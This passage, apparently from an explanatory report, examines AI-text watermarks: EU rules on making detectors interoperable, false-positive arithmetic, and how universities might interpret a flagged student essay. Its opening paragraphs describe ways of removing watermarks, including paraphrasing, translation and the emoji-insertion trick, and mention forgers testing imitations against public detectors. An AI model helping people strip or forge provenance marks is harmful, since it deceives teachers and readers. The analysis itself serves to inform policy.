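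Keeping a detector closed may not prevent much, because people can remove a watermark by translating or paraphrasing the text without using a detector. Aaronson mentions that they can also ask the chatbot to put emojis between the words of its answer, then delete the emojis. Deleting them changes the tokens before each word, so the detector calculates unrelated scores.

Secrecy therefore mostly inconveniences people who want to keep nearly all of the chatbot's wording. It may hinder forgers more, because someone who has partly learned a company's pattern needs to know whether an imitation would pass, and could use a public detector to find out.

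The risk of misreading is the better reason for caution, but it would justify clear reports and a strict threshold at least as much as a closed service. A strict threshold would miss more watermarks, but that seems acceptable for a tool that strangers can use to accuse one another.

### Checking for every company's mark

A school with access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's detectors couldn't tell whether an essay came from Gemini. Google's detector wouldn't recognise Claude's text either, because Google and Anthropic use different keys with their versions of the same method.

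Anthropic could solve this by giving Google its key, but Google could then produce text with Claude's watermark. It is safer for each company to keep its own key, check the text it receives and report whether it found its mark.

Puccetti builds on this idea in his study for the Commission. In his first scenario, a trusted authority sets up a central verifier, which companies join voluntarily. Anyone can submit a text through a public website. The verifier first looks for authentic metadata and, if it finds none, sends the text to each participating company's detector. In the second, several trusted third parties offer the same kind of check, and the companies need to standardise less. Neither system would recognise text from a company that did not take part.

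The more companies' detectors a text is checked with, the higher the chance of a false positive. If three detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, independently of one another, at least one of them will flag about 3% of human texts. To bring the combined rate back to 1%, each detector has to use a stricter threshold and will miss more of its own company's texts. The table starts from a detector that finds 80% of watermarked passages at a false positive rate of 1%, roughly OpenAI's figure for 200 tokens of psychology text, and assumes that all passages carry an equally strong signal.

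| Detectors run on each text | False positive rate allowed for each | Share of watermarked passages found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.33% | 68% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 53% |
| 103 | 0.01% | 29% |

The last row is an extreme case in which all 103 signatories to the provider part of the Code have their own text watermark. Many will rely on a larger company's watermark, and the problem would be smaller for longer texts. But a verifier that reported any positive result from any company would flag human writing far more often than each company's published false-positive rate.

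One of the Code's options, the "signpost", avoids most of this problem. It is a publicly readable signal in the content that shows which company's detector to use, so a checker needs to run only one. A signpost is easy to put in a file's metadata, but in text copied from a chat window it would have to be in the wording, where it would reduce the already limited choice of words available to the watermark. Anyone able to read it could also learn to remove or copy it. The Code requires that any signpost leave other watermarks as robust as before and include safeguards against misuse.

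Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Besides the signpost, they can choose a standard way for outside services to query each company's detector, which resembles Puccetti's second scenario. They can also build a joint detector that any other signatory may join, or find another solution that works comparably well. The Code does not oblige any public authority to run a central verifier.

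Neither of Puccetti's verifiers was available for text in early December, and no company had publicly committed to building one. According to The Next Web, the Commission was due to open two task forces for signatories in September. Those task forces would be an obvious place to agree on a shared service.

PPC Land reports that Google is relying on its SynthID partnerships to meet the February deadline. Massin, who heads Google's government affairs work with the EU institutions, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners. This approach already works for images, since Google's public site recognises marks from four companies. It doesn't yet work for text, because OpenAI marks ChatGPT's writing with textGrain and Massin doesn't name Anthropic as a partner.

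Even if the companies meet the deadline and connect their text detectors in February, they could still admit only verified experts, because the exception for free-form text has no end date.

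## Student essays: what a detected watermark shows, and how universities respond

Sarah Fisher, the Cardiff philosopher whom Ofgang interviewed, believes watermarking is a step in the right direction, in the classroom and elsewhere. She argues that people "place value on what humans produce", so it helps to know whether a human produced something. Teachers also want to know because a grade should reflect what the student can do. Jisc (2025), which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, suggests that students and teachers could also use watermarks to check whether people wrote the sources they cite.

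Mark Bassett, who is responsible for academic integrity at Charles Sturt University in Australia, is much more doubtful. In *Does ‘AI‑watermarking’ mean the party is over for cheating students?*, Bassett (2026) calls it "unwise" for universities to rely on watermarks or other detection tools, which can give them a false sense of security. He points out that students can evade a watermark with a second AI tool, and that Claude's detector can't recognise an essay written by DeepSeek.

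Fisher says the technology won't be perfect, so the two disagree mainly about how useful it can be despite its faults. Its usefulness depends on what happens to an essay before a teacher reads it.

### From the chatbot to the lecturer

Suppose a student in Amsterdam asks ChatGPT to write her 1,200-word essay on the causes of the French Revolution. The text carries the watermark if OpenAI has switched it on for her account and counts the answer as "eligible". If she uses a study app built on the same model, the text may not be watermarked, because the app's developer has to turn the watermark on.

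A student copies a chatbot's answer into a Word document, and the watermark is copied with it. She then rewrites the introduction, adds two quotations from the reading list and replaces some words she would never use. All these changes weaken the watermark.

She uploads the essay to the university's submission system, where Fisher imagined that software would "presumably, at some stage" recognise the chatbot's work. For now, the university has to send the essay to each company whose detector it has permission to use.

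The lecturer eventually receives a result. If it is positive, any of these may have happened:

- The company's model wrote the essay.
- The student wrote it in another language and the model translated it.
- The student wrote a draft and the model reworded much of it.
- The essay includes a long passage that the model wrote, perhaps as a quotation.
- Someone forged the watermark, or the student's own words happened to match the key.

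A negative result also has several possible explanations:

- The student wrote the essay without AI.
- A model wrote it, and the student or a second AI system then reworded or translated it.
- The text was too short, or its subject left the model too little choice of words.
- It came from another company's model, or from an open-weight model that adds no watermark.
- It came from ChatGPT outside the EU, or from a system that wasn't yet marking its text.

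Anthropic calls a detected mark a "not fully conclusive" signal, and says Claude may not be the original author because it may have been used for proofreading, translation or summarising. In its explanation of the method, the company says a watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". Bassett goes slightly further, saying that a watermark can't show whether AI was used to improve a text. A detector may well pick up extensive improvements, but the result looks the same as for an essay that Claude wrote.

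### A thousand essays

The share of flagged essays that are AI-written depends on the detector's false positive rate, how many students used AI, and how often the detector flags their essays. A false positive rate of 1% therefore doesn't mean that 99% of flagged essays are AI-written.

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which a model wrote 200 and students wrote 800 without any AI. The detector will wrongly flag about 8 of the 800. It will correctly flag 190 of the 200 if it finds 95% of AI-written essays, which is Rijo's figure for 400 tokens of unedited psychology text from OpenAI's models. Of the about 198 flagged essays, a model wrote 96%.

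The table repeats the calculation with OpenAI's detection rate after someone has changed a quarter of the words, and with fewer AI-written essays.

| AI-written essays in 1,000 | Detection rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | AI-written essays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 190 | 8 | 96% | 10 |
| 200 | 17% | 34 | 8 | 81% | 166 |
| 20 | 95% | 19 | 10 | 66% | 1 |
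| 20 | 17% | 3 | 10 | about 26% | 17 |

In the last row, roughly three in four flagged students did nothing wrong. The detector works exactly as it does in the second row, but there are fewer AI-written essays.

The same result follows from a short formula:

odds after a flag = odds before × detection rate ÷ false positive rate

If 200 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, the odds that any given essay is AI-written are 1 to 4 before the check. A detector that flags 17% of AI-written essays and 1% of human-written ones multiplies those odds by 17 when it finds a watermark, giving 17 to 4, or 81%. If 20 of the essays are AI-written, the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to 17 to 49, or about 26%.

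A university learns little from a negative result when students edit their essays. In the second row, the detector leaves 958 essays unflagged, and AI wrote 166 of them. That is 17%, compared with 20% of all essays.

These figures apply only if every AI-written essay came from a service whose watermark the detector can recognise. If only half of the 200 did, a 95% detection rate would produce 95 true flags instead of 190, and about 8 students who hadn't used AI would still be flagged.

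Adding detectors for other companies' watermarks would find more of the AI-written essays that the first detector misses. But three independent detectors would have a combined false positive rate of about 3%, so they would wrongly flag about 24 of the 800 human-written essays instead of 8.

Repeated testing raises the risk of a false flag for students, as it does for columnists. A student who writes 40 essays without AI during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the false positive rate is 1%, and a 0.4% chance if the rate is one in 10,000.

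Long essays make stricter thresholds practical. The detector found 17% of the earlier passages in which someone had changed a quarter of the words. That rate fits a signal about 1.4 standard deviations above chance, while the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is 2.3. In a text four times as long, with the same share of words changed, the signal would double to 2.7. The detector would then find about 66% of such texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and 36% at 0.1%.

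With the stricter threshold and 20 AI-written essays in 1,000, the university could expect about seven true flags and one false one, compared with three true and ten false before. If OpenAI's test passages had between 150 and 300 words, as their detection rate before editing suggests, the longer texts would have 600 to 1,200 words, a normal length for an essay. The calculation assumes that the signal is equally strong in all the texts, so real results would probably be somewhat worse.

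### When some AI help is allowed

In most classes, some students use AI for only part of their work. Bassett cites a 2026 survey in which 94% of British undergraduates said they used AI in their assessments, and a Turnitin report that found some AI use in more than 53% of the Australian university work its system had checked. Neither figure shows how many students broke a rule, because many courses allow some kinds of AI help.

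Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Watermark in the Classroom*, imagined a lecturer who lets students use AI to correct grammar but not to write. The lecturer receives a p-value for each essay, which is the chance that a text written entirely by a human would match the watermark at least as well. Flagging every essay with a p-value below 5% should wrongly flag about one human-written essay in twenty.

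In one simulation, 4% of human-written essays fell below the 5% threshold, as expected. But so did 25.5% of essays in which a model had corrected only the grammar, with the lecturer's permission.

This result is worse than Anthropic's remark about a "handful of corrections" would suggest. The threshold was looser than OpenAI's 1%, and the researchers used small open-weight models, which may have changed more words than they were told to. The result still shows that a lecturer can't assume permitted corrections are too slight to be detected, though it doesn't give a false positive rate for Claude or ChatGPT.

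#### Comparing essays with permitted work

Xie and colleagues propose comparing each new essay with others that followed the same rules. A lecturer could take old essays from before chatbots, have a model make only the permitted changes, and run the results through the detector. For a new essay, the lecturer then calculates

(1 + number of comparison essays with a signal at least as strong) ÷ (number of comparison essays + 1)

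and flags the essay if the result is 5% or less.

Suppose there are 99 comparison essays, and three of them have a signal at least as strong as the new essay's. The result is (3 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1) = 4%, so the lecturer flags the new essay. If ten of them did, the result would be 11%, and the lecturer would not flag it. As long as the comparison essays resemble the new one, at most 5% of students who follow the rules will have their essays flagged, however the permitted help affects the watermark.

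With only 15 comparison essays, the lowest possible result is 1 ÷ 16, or just over 6%, so a lecturer using a 5% limit could never flag anyone. A 5% limit requires at least 19 comparison essays, and a 1% limit requires at least 99.

The researchers tested three situations:

- **A large class** that reuses an assignment, so the lecturer has many similar essays.
- **A small class**, where the lecturer has to combine essays from different assignments. Each assignment then counts equally, however many students completed it. By the researchers' formula, a limit of 5% requires at least 19 past assignments, which few lecturers of a new seminar will have.
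- **A mixed class**, where the lecturer has many essays by native speakers of English and only a few by other students.

The researchers used one collection of 8,884 essays by non-native speakers on eight subjects and another of 385 essays by native speakers on 273 subjects. Two small models edited the essays using seven instructions, which ranged from correcting only spelling and grammar to expanding the student's text into a complete essay. The models used either Aaronson's watermark or the green-list method. The researchers had between 30 and 200 comparison essays in the first two situations.

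In those two situations, the method wrongly flagged about 5% of students or fewer on average. When only grammar correction was allowed, it found nearly all the essays that a model had greatly expanded, even with only 30 comparison essays. It was much worse at finding small violations, such as having the model repair awkward sentences as well as correct grammar. With 30 comparison essays, it found fewer than half of the essays that this had substantially changed, and the rate stayed low with more. These detection rates exclude essays with only minor changes.

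Permissive rules also make violations harder to find. A model that improves the logical order of an essay tends to correct its grammar too, so a lecturer who allows help with logical order can't detect help with grammar. Requests to improve readability or transitions led to more changes than requests to improve logic. A lecturer who allows help with reasoning but not with style might therefore have some chance of telling the two apart, but would need to test the particular instructions first.

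#### Students writing in a second language

When students gave the model the same permitted instruction, it changed non-native speakers' essays more and left a stronger watermark in them. A threshold based mainly on native speakers' essays therefore flagged too many essays by non-native speakers.

To reduce this effect, Xie and colleagues gave more weight to comparison essays with scores typical of non-native speakers. The next table shows one version of this adjustment, which used 385 essays by native speakers and only five by non-native speakers. The target rate for wrongly flagged essays was 5%, and the last column covers essays that a model had expanded.

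| AI help the lecturer allows | Non-native speakers wrongly flagged, no adjustment | Wrongly flagged, adjusted | Expanded essays found, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar only | 12.7% | 6.4% | 100% |
| Grammar and awkward sentences | 13.2% | 5.8% | 99.4% |
| Clearer wording within paragraphs | 9.4% | 4.7% | 97.3% |
| Logical order | 8.0% | 4.4% | 80.5% |
| Readability | 4.9% | 3.0% | 81.2% |
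| Transitions and flow | 8.6% | 5.4% | 76.2% |

The adjustment removes most of the unfairness in this test, but it requires the lecturer to sort students by first language before judging their work, and some students could reasonably object to that.

A real course would be harder than the simulation because students go back and forth with a chatbot while they write, whereas the models edited finished essays once. Detection rates also varied with the model and the watermark, so comparison essays edited with Claude may not be representative of essays edited with ChatGPT, and the lecturer may not know which one a student used.

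OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a watermark, so a lecturer couldn't rank essays by the strength of the signal. But the lecturer could have ChatGPT make the permitted changes to a hundred old essays and count how many the detector flagged. If it flagged 25, a flag on a new essay would be poor evidence of cheating.

### Watermarks or AI-text classifiers?

Many universities already have an AI-text classifier, and some have stopped using it. Xie and colleagues write that Vanderbilt University in Tennessee turned off Turnitin's classifier in August 2023 and other American universities soon followed. Chopra (2026), in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*, reported in October that universities were still reluctant to use these tools. Much of the distrust began with the tools available in 2023, and the best current ones make far fewer mistakes.

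In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested three classifiers on passages of about 500 words. It used 495 pre-ChatGPT passages by 99 well-known writers and generated others with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Half of the AI passages came from a simple request. For the other half, Epoch AI gave the model five samples of one author's work and asked it to imitate them.

| Classifier | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, simple request | AI passages missed, imitating an author |
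|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

The Decoder reports that Pangram also made almost no errors on medium and long texts in an earlier test on 1,992 human-written passages, including news articles, reviews and résumés.

On unedited text, the best classifiers look at least as good as OpenAI's watermark detector, though the comparison is rough because the texts differ in length and subject. Pangram may also produce false positives despite making none in 495 texts. If its true false positive rate were 0.6%, it would pass such a test without an error about one time in twenty. The test also used published authors, who may write less like a chatbot than first-year students do.

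Watermarks have an advantage over classifiers when a model imitates someone's writing. All three classifiers that Epoch AI tested missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing. A student who has a chatbot imitate five of their old essays may therefore get past a classifier, but the chatbot still uses the key to choose words, so the new essay carries the watermark. A thorough paraphrase destroys the watermark, but a classifier may still recognise the result as AI-written. Epoch AI didn't test paraphrasing, so its figures don't show how often classifiers do so.

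The evidence about non-native writers has changed too. Xie and colleagues cite research from 2023 that found classifiers biased against these writers. *A flag is not a verdict* describes a 2026 study of 160 long papers. The human-written ones were by non-native graduate students and dated from before 2019. Three of the four classifiers tested flagged none of the human-written papers. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if all 160 papers had been human-written, a classifier with a true false positive rate of nearly 2% could have made no errors. Graduate papers may also be easier to classify correctly than a school pupil's short essay in a new language.

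Watermark detectors don't measure writing style, so the unfairness in the classroom study affected only students who used permitted help. A university that switches from classifiers to watermarks might therefore protect second-language writers who work without help but put those who use permitted help at greater risk.

The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* warns that running several AI detectors, or comparing an essay with the student's earlier writing, doesn't independently confirm a positive result. Two classifiers can easily make the same mistake, because both rely on style. A lecturer who has seen one positive result may also start noticing "formulaic" phrases they would otherwise have ignored.

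A watermark detector and a classifier are less likely to both flag a human-written essay by mistake than either is alone. If each has a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, both will flag one in 10,000 human-written essays. But if a student had Claude translate her essay, both may correctly detect Claude's wording, and their agreement doesn't show who thought of the argument or whether the course allowed translation.

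### The University of Amsterdam's own chatbot

Some universities now give students a chatbot, which makes a detected watermark even harder to interpret. The University of Amsterdam's UvA AI Chat runs on other companies' models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to Hemmer's *UvA investigates impact of AI watermarks on its own chatbot*, the university is examining whether the companies' watermarks remain intact after its software processes the text.

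The watermark could disappear if the university's software reworded answers or changed certain settings on an older Claude model. If the university uses OpenAI's models through the API, it may have to enable the watermark itself.

The university is also trying to work out whether the law treats it as a provider or a user of AI. Hemmer reports that the AI Act isn't entirely clear about organisations that build on other companies' models. UvA AI Chat seems to fit the European Commission's definition of a provider's system, if building a chat service around someone else's model counts as developing a system.

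The marking duty applies to the university only if it is a provider, not if it is only a deployer. As a provider, it has to show that the watermarks work in its own product, just as a start-up does when it builds an app on another company's model.

In Amsterdam, a positive result from Claude's detector might mean that a student used the university's service as intended. The detector can't distinguish that from writing the essay in a private Claude account, so a lecturer would need to know what the student had declared and what the course allowed.

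### Can a watermark support a misconduct case?

Early guidance treats a detected watermark as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of cheating. *AI × Learning* (2026), a newsletter from Duke Kunshan University in China, warned staff in August against treating a watermark as a "verdict", because even proofreading with AI could leave one. It recommended that the university's integrity policy explain plainly what a watermark can show, before rumours reached students.

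akesha, in *A watermark is not proof*, would let a detected watermark "support a conversation with a student". On its own, it shouldn't lead to an allegation, a lower grade or a disciplinary finding.

Papercheck (2026), a commercial checking service, also concludes that a watermark alone isn't enough to prove misconduct, but bases this on how often detectors miss watermarks. Missed watermarks mainly make negative results less reliable. They also weaken positive results, since a flag from a detector that finds 17% of AI-written essays is weaker evidence than one from a detector that finds 95%. But even a detector that never missed a watermark couldn't show whether Claude had translated an essay or made it up.

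How much a positive result proves depends on what the student says and what the rules allow. If a course bans all use of AI and the student denies using Claude, a positive result at a strict threshold on a long essay contradicts her. If she says that Claude translated her work, the same result is consistent with her account. In that case, the lecturer would do better to ask for her original draft.

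Checking a second essay by the same student can also help, as long as the lecturer chooses it before seeing any result. Suppose that 2% of students have AI write every essay and then change a quarter of the words. One flag raises the probability that a student is in this group from 2% to 26%, and a flag on a second essay raises it to about 86%. The second flag is informative because a chance match with the key shouldn't recur, whereas a classifier can repeatedly mistake a student's style for AI writing.

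The university should also tell the student which detector it used, which text it submitted and what false positive rate the company has published. Without these details, she can't challenge the result properly, especially if she can't use the detector herself. Bassett lists procedural fairness, accuracy, bias and successful lawsuits by students among the concerns that have led institutions to give up AI detection. In one of the cases Bassett links to, a student at Adelphi University in New York won against an accusation of AI plagiarism.

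### Changing the assessment instead

A university most needs to know how much of an essay's thinking is the student's own, and even a perfect detector would not show that. In *Watermarks are not the solution*, Earp (2026) introduces a paper on academic publishing that he wrote with three colleagues. They argue that the presence of AI-influenced text may be a poor guide to how much a person contributed intellectually. One researcher may spend years on an experiment and let Claude write it up, while another may write every sentence of a paper herself but take all its ideas from a chatbot.

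This complicates Fisher's argument that people value what humans produce. A watermark measures something close to what readers value if they care about the wording, but not if they care about the thinking. A teacher of creative writing might value the wording, and a language teacher also has good reason to care who chose the words, but a chemistry lecturer may care much less.

Bassett concludes more generally that universities should stop trying to police AI use and look for evidence of learning. He cites the educational psychologist Jason Lodge of the University of Queensland, who makes the same case. Australia's higher education regulator has suggested a way to do this, in which assessments would build on one another throughout a degree and every subject would include at least one "secure" task, such as an oral presentation, a supervised practical or work done in class. The university would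 also verify that the person completing the task is the enrolled student.

Turnitin reported a similar change in *"Responsible" Use of AI in Education is a Range* (2026), saying that many institutions had "moved from detection to integration" and wanted AI tools they could adapt for teaching. Turnitin sells software to these institutions, so its press release isn't a neutral survey, but its claim is consistent with the decisions of universities that have turned off their classifiers.

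New South Wales took a stricter approach in August 2026, when the Australian state moved to ban take-home assignments for pupils in Year 12, the last year of school. A ban makes it much harder to hand in a chatbot's essay, but it also removes a chance to practise research and revision over several weeks. Bassett objects to a general return to in-person assessment because it doesn't work for students who study entirely online and doesn't prepare anyone to work with AI.

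Secure tasks also take time. A lecturer who spent 15 minutes discussing each of 1,000 essays with its author would need 250 hours. Talking only to the 42 students whose essays the detector flagged in the second row of the earlier table would take 10.5 hours, but it would miss 166 of the 200 students who submitted AI-written essays. A university could also talk to a random sample of students whose essays weren't flagged, so that no student could count on avoiding the conversation by changing a quarter of the words.
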